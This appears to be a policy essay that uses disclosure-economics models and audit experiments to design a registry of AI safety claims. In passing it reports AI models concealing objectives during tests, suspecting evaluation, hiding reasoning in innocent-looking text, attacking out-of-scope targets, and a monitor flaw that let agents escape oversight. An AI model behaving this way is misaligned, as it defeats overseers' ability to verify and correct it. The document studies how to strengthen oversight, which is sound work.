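Most claims are partly true, so suppose a claim's quality is the share of it that an audit would confirm, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the quality and wants readers to rate the claim as highly as possible. Readers learn the quality only from an audit, and they rate each unaudited claim at the average quality of all unaudited claims. Without any audits, they rate every claim ½. A developer whose claim is above ½ can therefore get a higher rating by having it audited. The average of the remaining claims is then ¼, so developers with claims between ¼ and ½ have them audited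 too. The average keeps halving until only worthless claims remain unaudited. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument holds only if readers know that the claim exists and that the developer could have had it audited, and if the audit is free and accurate. Readers also have to draw the harsh conclusion, and experiments can test whether real people do. Grossman restricted the argument to statements that anyone can verify cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond. He excluded statements like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because nobody knows what "best" means.

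### When audits cost money

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Suppose that an audit costs the developer c, measured on the same scale as the readers' ratings. There will be some cut-off quality, t, at which the developer doesn't mind whether the claim gets an audit. Claims below t go unaudited, and since their qualities lie evenly between 0 and t, readers rate them at t/2. A claim right at the cut-off would earn t from an audit, less the cost. The two options have to be equal there:

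t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With a cost of 0.1, claims below 0.2 stay unaudited. If the cost is ½ or more, nobody commissions an audit at all.

A missing audit can therefore mean different things for different companies. If an audit costs a large laboratory 0.05 and a start-up 0.3, the laboratory will leave claims below 0.1 unaudited and the start-up will leave claims below 0.6. A reader should rate the laboratory's unaudited claims at 0.05 on average and the start-up's at 0.3. The cost includes the auditor's fee and any risk the company sees that an audit will reveal its methods to a competitor or give material to someone who wants to sue it.

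*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that costs don't always stop the unravelling. When very bad outcomes are common enough, readers think so badly of silence that even companies with mediocre news will pay to disclose it. The 2c rule assumes an even spread from 0 to 1, which has no such extreme outcomes, so it may overstate how much a developer could hide about the gravest hazards, provided that readers do imagine the worst when a developer stays silent.

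They also let the cost vary from company to company and assumed that outsiders can't observe it. A company with a low cost may then disclose fairly bad news. They tested the idea on managers' forecasts of their firms' earnings and found a substantial number of negative surprises, which the simpler models would rule out. So a registry might receive some unflattering audits voluntarily.

### When some claims can't have an audit

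Ronald Dye's 1985 model has no disclosure cost, but some sellers in it have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. The equivalent for a registry is a claim that nobody can audit, for an innocent reason that readers can't verify.

Take 200 claims. Half of them can't have an audit, for reasons unrelated to their quality, so their average quality is ½. Audits of the other 100 are free. Let h be the quality below which the developer prefers to keep quiet. Then 100h of the auditable claims go unaudited, with an average quality of h/2. Readers can't tell the two kinds of unaudited claim apart, so they give all of them the overall average:

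(100 × ½ + 100h × h/2) / (100 + 100h) = (1 + h²) / (2 + 2h)

At the cut-off, a claim receives h with an audit and this average without one. Setting the two equal gives h² + 2h − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is h = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So developers can hide about 41 poor claims among the 100 innocent ones. The poor claims should be rated about 0.21 on average but get 0.41. The innocent claims should be rated 0.5 but also get 0.41, so honest developers get lower ratings because others stay silent.

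As unauditable claims become rarer, the range of weak claims that can stay hidden among them shrinks slowly. If a share q of all claims can't be audited, the same steps give a cut-off of √q / (1 + √q). With q at 10%, claims below about 0.24 can still stay hidden, and with q at 1%, claims below about 0.09 can. Audit costs raise the cut-off further. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines the two problems. With half of all claims unauditable, an audit cost of 0.1 raises the cut-off from 0.41 to about 0.52.

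*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes Dye's result as a common theme of this literature: the sender discloses everything if he can prove any true claim, but not if he can't prove a lack of evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. When the seller finds that the product is bad, he says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. This is a good reason for a registry to publish audits that end as undetermined, one of the four outcomes in Vishwarupe and colleagues' method, as well as those with firmer results.

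### Why an entry should give the reason

Innocent reasons for a missing audit are common in AI. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort safety claims by the evidence they need. Behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability or put limits on a particular bias, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. An auditor would have to examine the model's internal computations to settle that question, and Seth and Sankarapu think the methods for this are still too immature.

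The claims with the best excuse for a missing audit are also among the most important. Dye's calculation assumes that the excuse is unrelated to the claim's quality. A developer could make that assumption false by shifting its doubtful claims towards subjects that nobody knows how to test.

The developer can also be partly responsible for the excuse that nobody can check a claim. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that used a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detectors needed access that outside auditors don't usually have. The excuse may therefore mean either that no method exists or that the developer hasn't let anyone use a promising one.

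An entry for an unaudited claim should therefore give the reason it was not audited and the name of whoever confirmed that reason. The categories below follow from the models and from this distinction.

| Reason for no audit | Who could confirm it | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted method can test the claim | Several auditors, independently of the developer | Little about whether it is true; it rests on the developer's word |
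| A method exists but the developer refused access | The auditor who asked | Grounds for suspicion, unless the refusal has a convincing explanation |
| The audit would cost too much | An auditor's written estimate | The claim may be weak; how weak depends on the cost |
| No auditor has tried | Registry staff | Very little, if auditors choose the claims; more if the developer does |
| The claim is too vague to audit | Registry staff | The developer could fix this by rewriting it |

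Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. They say the developer should give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them the reason. A registry could publish a short version of that reason.

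Confirming the reasons for missing audits would help even if staff missed some. In the 200-claim example, suppose they verify and label 90 of the 100 innocent cases. Readers can then correctly value those 90 claims at their average of 0.5. Only 10 innocent claims remain mixed in with the poor ones, so the cut-off falls from 0.41 to about 0.23. But if staff accepted every excuse without checking it, poor claims could also get the label, which would make them look more respectable.

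For some claims, a warranty might substitute for an audit. Grossman noted that buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can assure them of its quality. A developer could likewise promise compensation if its coding agent deletes a customer's data. This would not work for claims about catastrophic risk, where the first failure might be the disaster itself and the compensation would be worth nothing.

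### Splitting and merging claims

A registry that counts claims gives developers an incentive to split the audited ones. Suppose the developer splits each of its 5 audited claims into 5 smaller ones. "The model refuses requests for help with weapons" becomes separate claims about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and conventional weapons. The same audits now cover 25 of 40 claims, which raises the audited share from 25% to 62.5% without changing the 15 unaudited claims, 6 of which are false.

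Merging unaudited claims raises the audited share just as well. If the developer combines its 15 unaudited claims into 3 broad ones, 5 of its 8 claims have an audit, which is also 62.5%. A developer could even split a failed claim into five parts, so that four pass and one fails.

A registry could partly deter developers from splitting claims to raise their audited percentage by fixing the boundaries between claims before anyone decides which to audit. Splitting a claim would then be risky, because the developer wouldn't yet know whether it would be audited. It would also help to leave percentages off the front page. A reader learns more from "nothing audited on deception or cyberattacks" than from "62.5% audited", and splitting a weapons claim into five wouldn't hide the lack of audits in those other areas.

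### Rewording a claim until it passes

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "restricted-claim shopping". In their scheming example, the claimed ceiling is 10% and the true rate is 25%. A developer that learns the true rate early can raise the ceiling to 30% and pass. It could also keep the 10% ceiling and add the words "under test conditions", where the rate is 5%.

Both new claims are true, and auditors usually want a more accurate claim. But the entry now reads "confirmed", and the reader never sees the claim that would have failed. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors set the threshold in advance and report the original wording beside the restricted one. They concede that this relies on readers noticing that the new claim is weaker.

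The email case from Zhao et al. shows how innocent the rewording can look. The auditable version of the firm's claim already lets one approval cover a batch of documents, but it still failed because someone had confirmed one email only in the agent's chat window. The firm could rewrite the policy to count such a click as approval, and that email would then comply without any change to how the agent works.

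A registry could handle this by never deleting a claim. The 10% claim would stay in the list, marked as withdrawn, with a link to the 30% claim that replaced it and the dates of both. If the developer withdrew it after an auditor had started work, the entry should also show that. This would not reveal changes made before publication, because a developer that tests privately and then publishes only the 30% claim leaves no earlier wording to compare.

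### Saying less

The easiest way for a developer to avoid having unaudited claims is to make no claims. A developer that publishes 20 specific claims and has 5 of them audited will have 15 unaudited claims in the registry. A rival that publishes only 5 low-risk claims and has them all audited will have none, though it has told the public less. A badly designed registry could therefore lead companies to publish less safety information, which would be worse than having no registry.

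Grossman argues that sellers don't benefit from being vague, because customers assume the worst. But his customers can see the size of the box and know that the seller has counted the apples. Readers of a system card don't know how many tests the developer ran or what it could have claimed. If a card doesn't mention whether a model helps users plan fraud, the developer may have got a bad result or may not have tested for it.

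For readers to notice a missing claim, someone has to publish a list of topics that every developer should address. The registry would then show "no claim" under fraud if a developer had said nothing about it. The mandatory measures in Buckley and colleagues' proposal are a version of this. Official guidance alone may not be enough. Raji and colleagues cite research on American companies' climate reporting under guidance from the securities regulator. Some companies disclosed nothing, some used boilerplate, and others gave detailed figures on emissions and energy use.

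If the registry uses a topic list, developers will put their effort into the listed topics, and the list will be out of date whenever models learn to do something new. The registry would need to accept claims outside the list and revise the list often. It should label vague claims, such as "very low alignment risk" from the Claude Sonnet 5 card, as claims that nobody could audit as written, so that a developer gains nothing in the registry by choosing a vague claim over a number.

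### Visibility, or someone else's choice

So far the developer has decided which claims to submit, and the registry has only made that choice visible. The case for stopping there is that it is cheap, needs no new law, and leaves auditors free to work where they think they can do the most good. In the 20-claim example, listing every claim changes "5 out of 5 passed" into "5 out of 20 checked", and any journalist or customer can ask about the other 15. But the list changes the developer's behaviour only if someone important to the developer reads it and reacts.

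Other fields have mostly not relied on the audited party to volunteer. Raji and colleagues compare thirteen audit schemes by how they select what to examine. Three are voluntary, and none of these is a third-party scheme. Of the ten third-party schemes, five cover everyone in their field, one selects at random, and the remaining four use risk, complaints or both. (These schemes mostly choose companies or products, so they are an imperfect guide to choosing between claims.)

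One alternative is to let the auditor set the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen. An auditor with this freedom could go straight to the claims a developer seemed reluctant to discuss. Raji and colleagues describe two hiring software companies that influenced their own audits. Pymetrics helped frame the questions, and HireVue controlled both the scope and the public communication of the results. They conclude that when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

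The auditor should probably control some of the timing too. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among their options. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

But auditors are also selective, because they have their own specialities. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what is most risky. If an auditor who is good at testing chatbots checks five chatbot claims in a set of twenty, readers still learn little about the other fifteen.

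### Random draws and risk-based choices

Of these rules, only random selection lets readers generalise in a simple way from the audited claims to the rest. It also affects what developers write. If an institute audits 5 of 20 claims at random, every false claim has a 25% chance of an audit, and the developer can't lower that chance by guessing what the institute cares about.

This works only if the institute draws the claims after the developer has fixed its list. The developer also can't be free to decline a claim and wait for another draw, because it could keep declining until the institute had five true claims, and the result would be the same as if it had chosen them itself. A declined claim should stay in the sample, with the refusal recorded.

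A random draw, however, ignores stakes. It gives a claim about the model's help with biological weapons the same chance of being audited as a claim about the accuracy of its restaurant recommendations. Risk-based selection corrects this, and it usually finds more problems for the same money. Suppose 8 of the 20 claims look suspicious because of past incidents, and 4 of those 8 are false. Five audits from this group will find 2.5 false claims on average, compared with 1.5 for five drawn at random from the whole list, and they are certain to find at least one. But a 50% failure rate in the suspicious group does not mean that half of all the developer's claims are false.

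An institute could sensibly audit every claim where an error might kill many people, plus a random sample of the rest. Each registry entry would have to state whether the claim was chosen for its stakes or at random, because readers can learn something about the unaudited claims from a pass in the random group but little from a pass in the high-stakes group.

### The case for auditing the whole company

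*Frontier AI Auditing* raises the more basic objection that the company as a whole is the most important unit to audit, because an auditor can be right about one component and still mislead people about the company's risk. One form of this error is "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the best-behaved system and overlooks a more dangerous one elsewhere in the company. A company may run internal research models with far more permissions than its public chatbot and publish no claims about them. Randomly selecting which of the 20 claims to audit would not help, because none of them would cover those models.

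Safe components can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help with it when the user splits the task across several, or when other software connects the model to tools. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's files exposed. Anyone who stole those files could run the model without the safeguards, so several accurate claims about the safeguards would become irrelevant.

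These arguments show that even a complete registry of audited claims could leave out a company's biggest risks. The main difficulty with a whole-company audit is its breadth. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions, because auditors with vague instructions produce results that are hard to interpret or enforce. "This company manages its risks adequately" is as vague as "our agent is safe". Whole-company audits are also still some way off. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, in which one person spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's agent monitoring.

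Company audits and the registry can complement each other. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could compare the company's tests with its published claims and find the tests whose results the company never turned into claims. No outsider can do this from a system card, and it is the most direct check on a developer that avoids scrutiny by making fewer claims. The registry could keep the company audit precise by requiring separate entries for its findings, including entries for the models and offices that the auditor didn't examine.

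## Experiments on readers and on auditors

According to disclosure theory, people suspect the worst when a seller stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a simple two-player game. The sender privately learns how good something is and must either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then acts on the report or the silence. As with Grossman's boxes of apples, the sender does best if the receiver's estimate is high, while the receiver does best if it is accurate.

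If receivers reasoned as Grossman's customers do, nearly every sender would report. In the experiment, senders reported good news and withheld bad news. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. Senders who withheld more tended to expect receivers to react more favorably to silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many of them believed that the hidden news was better than it was. In an earlier draft, also called *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin and colleagues blamed this "fundamental failure in consumer inferences" for how little businesses volunteer about the quality of their products.

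### What over-trusting readers cost

A few trusting readers can do a lot of damage to a claim registry. Take the earlier example in which the quality of claims is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and audits are free. Suppose that a share n of readers ignore the missing audit and rate every unaudited claim at ½. The other readers reason correctly and rate it at t/2, where t is the quality below which developers avoid an audit. A developer who cares about the average rating is indifferent when

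t = n × ½ + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n / (1 + n)

If everyone reasons correctly, nothing stays hidden. If a quarter of readers are too trusting, developers can hide every claim with a quality below 0.2, which is as much as they could hide if each audit cost them 0.1. If half of readers are too trusting, the cut-off rises to a third. Cheaper audits would not solve this, because these developers avoid even free audits.

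Jin and colleagues limit their finding to receivers who had not had repeated feedback. The people who would use a registry get very different amounts of feedback. A company that buys a coding agent will find out within weeks if the agent deletes files. An insurer learns more slowly, from the insurance claims it pays. A regulator relying on a statement about biological weapons may get no feedback until there is a disaster. Insurers and regulators also employ specialists who can call the developer and ask why nobody has audited a claim, which laboratory receivers could not do. The experiment is therefore a reason to worry that these readers would over-trust a blank entry, but it does not estimate by how much.

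A registry could supply some of the missing feedback by reporting what happened when auditors checked claims that had long gone unaudited. If the institutes chose those claims at random, readers would probably learn more from a result such as "of 40 such claims, 18 failed" than from a general warning about missing audits.

Readers can also be too suspicious. Bond and Zeng, in *Silence is Safest*, cite a field study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones disclosed them to stand out from lower-rated ones. A developer with an excellent reputation might likewise not bother to have a modest claim audited, and a reader who assumed the worst would then misjudge it.

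### When labels make the blanks look better

A registry will always have some labelled claims next to many unlabelled ones, and the labels can change how people judge the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the summer of 2017 they recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 fabricated. One group saw no labels, while the other saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the fabricated headlines.

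On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a fabricated headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But ratings rose for headlines without a warning, from 0.220 to 0.229 for fabricated ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones, which never carried a warning. These changes are small, and Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people did not notice the warning, which copied a discreet one that Facebook was using. Across all headlines, the rise for unlabelled ones was still about a third as large as the drop for labelled ones.

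The second study, in February 2019, used a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp. All 1,568 participants had said they were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 fabricated headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the fabricated headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

| Share of headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
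|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Fabricated, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, unstamped fabricated headlines did better than they would have done without any fact-checking. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this advantage. The second study therefore repeated the first result with new people, different headlines and a different question, though the same team ran both.

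People had good reason to draw the inference. The researchers had told the "FALSE" only group that an unstamped headline had either not been checked or been found true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines this group saw, 16 (80%) were true, compared with 50% of the whole set. In the group with both stamps, 4 of the 8 unstamped headlines were true, so they were no more likely to be true than the set as a whole. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the effect "is actually perfectly rational".

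For a registry, the danger is greatest if it publishes only the bad results, such as claims that an audit has restricted. Suppose that 6 of a developer's 20 claims are false and an institute catches one of them. Readers become more suspicious of that claim and a little more trusting of the other five false ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings increase belief in false news overall if checkers catch fewer than about a third of the false items. The averages for fabricated headlines in their first study put the break-even point closer to a fifth, but one in six is below both figures. They add that the effect may be smaller where people know that most items are unchecked, as is currently the case with AI safety claims.

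### "Unaudited" as a label

The obvious remedy is to publish passes as well as failures and to mark everything else "unaudited". Pennycook and colleagues' experiment supports publishing passes, but it didn't test an "unchecked" label. Participants had to remember from the instructions what a missing stamp meant, and many didn't. When the only stamp was "FALSE", 38.3% said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. When verified headlines were stamped too, the figure fell to 16.0%, even though that group's instructions had said that unstamped headlines were unchecked. An explicit label would probably help the readers who still misread the blank, since they wouldn't have to remember a rule.

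It would also have a drawback. When both kinds of stamp were in use, people's willingness to share true headlines without a stamp fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. A start-up that makes accurate claims but cannot afford an auditor would be in the same position. "Unaudited: no auditor has tried" might do it less harm than "unaudited" alone, and "unaudited: developer refused access" would direct suspicion at companies that deserve it. Readers might not notice the difference, though. An inexpensive test would be to show several versions of the same entry to people who buy AI systems and ask how much they would rely on the claim.

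This would be worth testing on real buyers. Sharing a headline takes no effort, and the participants were only imagining doing it. An insurer reading a registry has to set a price, and a hospital choosing an AI system may spend months on the decision. These readers could be more careful than people on Mechanical Turk, or less careful if a purchasing department treats checking the registry as a formality and accepts any page containing the word "audited".

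### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

Even a perfectly designed label is misleading if the audit behind it is dishonest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually direct evidence about dishonest audits, from a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly audit. The auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not stay with the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

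But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

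The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
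- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found extensive false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Almost three quarters of the audit readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have reported whatever number would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, audits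 showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checks did.

Under the new rules, this gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. It disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 points remained for water pollutants. Audit readings for airborne particles still showed some suspicious clustering, with 39% falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm reported higher pollution where the pool paid than where the plant paid. This makes it unlikely that the new rules succeeded merely by attracting more honest auditors. It also suggests that a registry would leave much of the problem unsolved if it vetted auditors for competence and good character but then let developers hire whichever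 they liked.

### Why the plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The plants with the highest readings accounted for most of the reduction. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for a safety registry, because the reform changed the pollution itself as well as the paperwork.

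However, the plants had a strong reason to respond. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them at least once, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. A developer might lose some customers over a registry entry that read "claim contradicted", but an insurer or a buyer cannot cut off its electricity. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what honest audits achieve when the readers have no power to punish.

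Pollution is also much easier to audit than AI. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, and auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so two competent engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers. Competent, honest auditors could easily disagree about whether an AI model poses "very low alignment risk".

Even though audits were compulsory and the penalty could be closure, roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under both sets of rules. Some plants had shut down or changed their products, others disputed that the requirement applied to them, and others risked the penalty. A compulsory AI registry would still need its "unaudited" label.

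Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Even if a pool pays auditors well, a plant can still bribe them when nobody re-measures. Re-measurement doesn't stop auditors from winning business through a reputation for leniency if plants still choose them. And random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. A registry that borrowed only the cheapest part of the package would have little reason to expect the same results.

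### The objection to a market in AI audits

Some people hope that competition between auditors would lead them to keep inventing better AI safety tests. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed that governments set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that volunteered would choose one of these verifiers and, if certified, receive partial protection from certain lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

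Verifiers would compete on speed and price instead, Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government certification too, but the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival, whereas an agency that refused to be lenient would have lost business immediately.

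Customers would ordinarily push for stricter audits. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspector, even if the builder doesn't, because the buyer doesn't want it to burn down. Scholl thinks some AI buyers would prefer a lenient verifier, because they want features and would bear only part of the harm if something went wrong. That preference would also weaken a registry, which relies on readers preferring well-audited claims to poorly audited ones. His point seems right for risks that fall on strangers, such as an attack on someone else's network, but weaker for failures like deleted files, where the buyer suffers the loss.

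The evidence from Gujarat supports his diagnosis. Competition there had driven the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

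Scholl also rejects random assignment, which was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. He thinks it "destroys the competitive incentives" that were supposed to produce better tests, since a verifier that cannot win clients has no reason to innovate. The objection is serious for AI, because auditors still need to invent many of their methods. The Gujarat reform didn't test it, because auditors there only had to use existing equipment honestly.

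But random assignment only ends competition for clients. The Gujarat auditors could still earn 50% more by being accurate (52,500 rupees instead of 35,000), and a scheme for AI could reward auditors who find real problems that others missed. It could also pay for research on new tests separately from the audits. Someone would have to judge which audits were good, which is harder than comparing two readings from a chimney, but auditors would have a reason to improve without a reason to please the developer.

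### Pooled money, open accounts and checks on the checkers

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would buy between 16 and 33 audits at the lowest assurance level, so money need not be the main obstacle.

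Control of the fund is more difficult. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. If contributions remained voluntary, a company that disliked its audits could leave, and the fund's managers would know it. A legal duty to contribute would make the arrangement much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

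They also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that neither side gets too comfortable with the other. The old system in Gujarat already had a form of rotation, a three-year limit, but its auditors still misreported on a large scale. If a plant can freely choose its next auditor, rotation may only force it to find another lenient firm. Rotation would probably work better if the fund chose the replacement.

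A less ambitious reply to Scholl is to let developers keep paying auditors but publish the details. A registry entry could state who paid for the audit, how much, what share of the auditor's income came from that developer, and whether the auditor's staff owned shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors often recruit from AI companies, and that these recruits may be unable to sell their shares for some time. Readers should know this, and publishing it costs very little. But disclosure can give readers reason to distrust an audit without giving them a better one. Everyone in Gujarat knew that plants paid their auditors, and the regulator responded by no longer taking the audits seriously.

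Standard contracts could remove some of the pressure on auditors. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required payment upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee when it dislikes the rating. The flat fee in Gujarat served the same purpose. An AI audit contract could fix the fee before work begins and give the auditor the right to publish its conclusion. These terms would protect the auditor during that audit, but the auditor could still fear that the developer will hire someone else for the next one.

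Someone therefore has to inspect the auditors. The United States created a body for this in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. The body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Koivula and Tlaie propose formal accreditation for AI assessors and a protected channel for them to report interference. Gujarat's old system shows the limits of accreditation. Its auditors held certificates that could be withdrawn, but nobody routinely repeated their measurements.

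In a back-check of an AI audit, a second team would re-run a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. This suits claims about measurable behaviour, if the developer keeps the old version available. Back-checks are less likely to catch an auditor who files few reports. If each false report has a 20% chance of a back-check, and every back-check exposes the falsehood, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 49% for an auditor who files three. An AI auditor may complete only a few large audits a year, so a registry would have to check a much higher share of them to deter cheating as effectively.

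The institutes that maintained a shared registry could check one another's audits. If UK AISI audited a claim, CAISI could repeat part of the work, and neither would depend on the developer's fees. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks were ineligible to audit the plants in the experiment, so they had no business to gain or lose there. National institutes would have more at stake, because each would need the other's cooperation for the next audit and so might be reluctant to embarrass the other in public.

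## Observation: which AI safety claims outsiders check today

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful source on outside checks because several organisations tested the model before its release, including UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. The table below lists seven safety topics on which OpenAI reported a result or an outsider tested Astra, sorted by the deepest outside check each received.

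"Developer alone" means that OpenAI ran and scored the test and named no outsider who had repeated it. "Limited access" means that an outsider tested Astra mainly by giving it prompts or tasks. "Deep access" means that the outsider could also examine internal code or records, or question the staff responsible. An outside test counts only towards the behaviour it measured.

| Safety topic | Deepest outside check | Basis for the sorting |
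|---|---|---|
| About half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks | Developer alone | OpenAI's tasks, simulation and grader |
| Signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test | Developer alone | OpenAI's count from the same simulation |
| Reasoning that is harder to monitor than in earlier models | Developer alone | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Ability to hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text | Developer alone | Outside critics worked from the published card |
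| Attacks on out-of-scope targets in simulated hacking | Limited access | UK AISI ran the exercises |
| Deception | Limited access | Apollo Research tested the model |
| Capabilities in biology | Limited access | SecureBio tested the model for four working days |

None of the seven received a deep check. They are only a selection from a very long card, so the four-to-three split should not be read as a percentage.

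Some of the placements are doubtful. UK AISI produced its own finding instead of checking a claim that OpenAI had already written, and the same may be true of the other two outside tests. If an audit has to check a stated claim against stated criteria, perhaps none of the seven topics had one. Apollo's placement also assumes that it tested through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. Charnock and colleagues report that outsiders have typically tested models this way.

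The hardest case is a review that the table leaves out. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had deep access to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A monitor also graded the Codex simulation, but the review did not test the figures of 34 and 73. Those figures depend on whether a monitor that sees every turn rates each one's severity correctly, whereas METR and Redwood were looking for ways to escape the monitor.

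The row on monitoring gives an example of a developer publishing an embarrassing result about its own model. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, had become substantially harder to monitor. Readers have only OpenAI's word for the size of the decline, and an outsider might have found a larger one.

### Counts across the industry

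Astra's card seems fairly typical. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave outsiders more access, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public. Current practice reached at most limited assurance, the lowest of the four assurance levels.

Developers' written policies leave them free to continue this way. Charnock and colleagues quote three policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A developer could skip an outside check of an inconvenient claim without breaking any of these promises.

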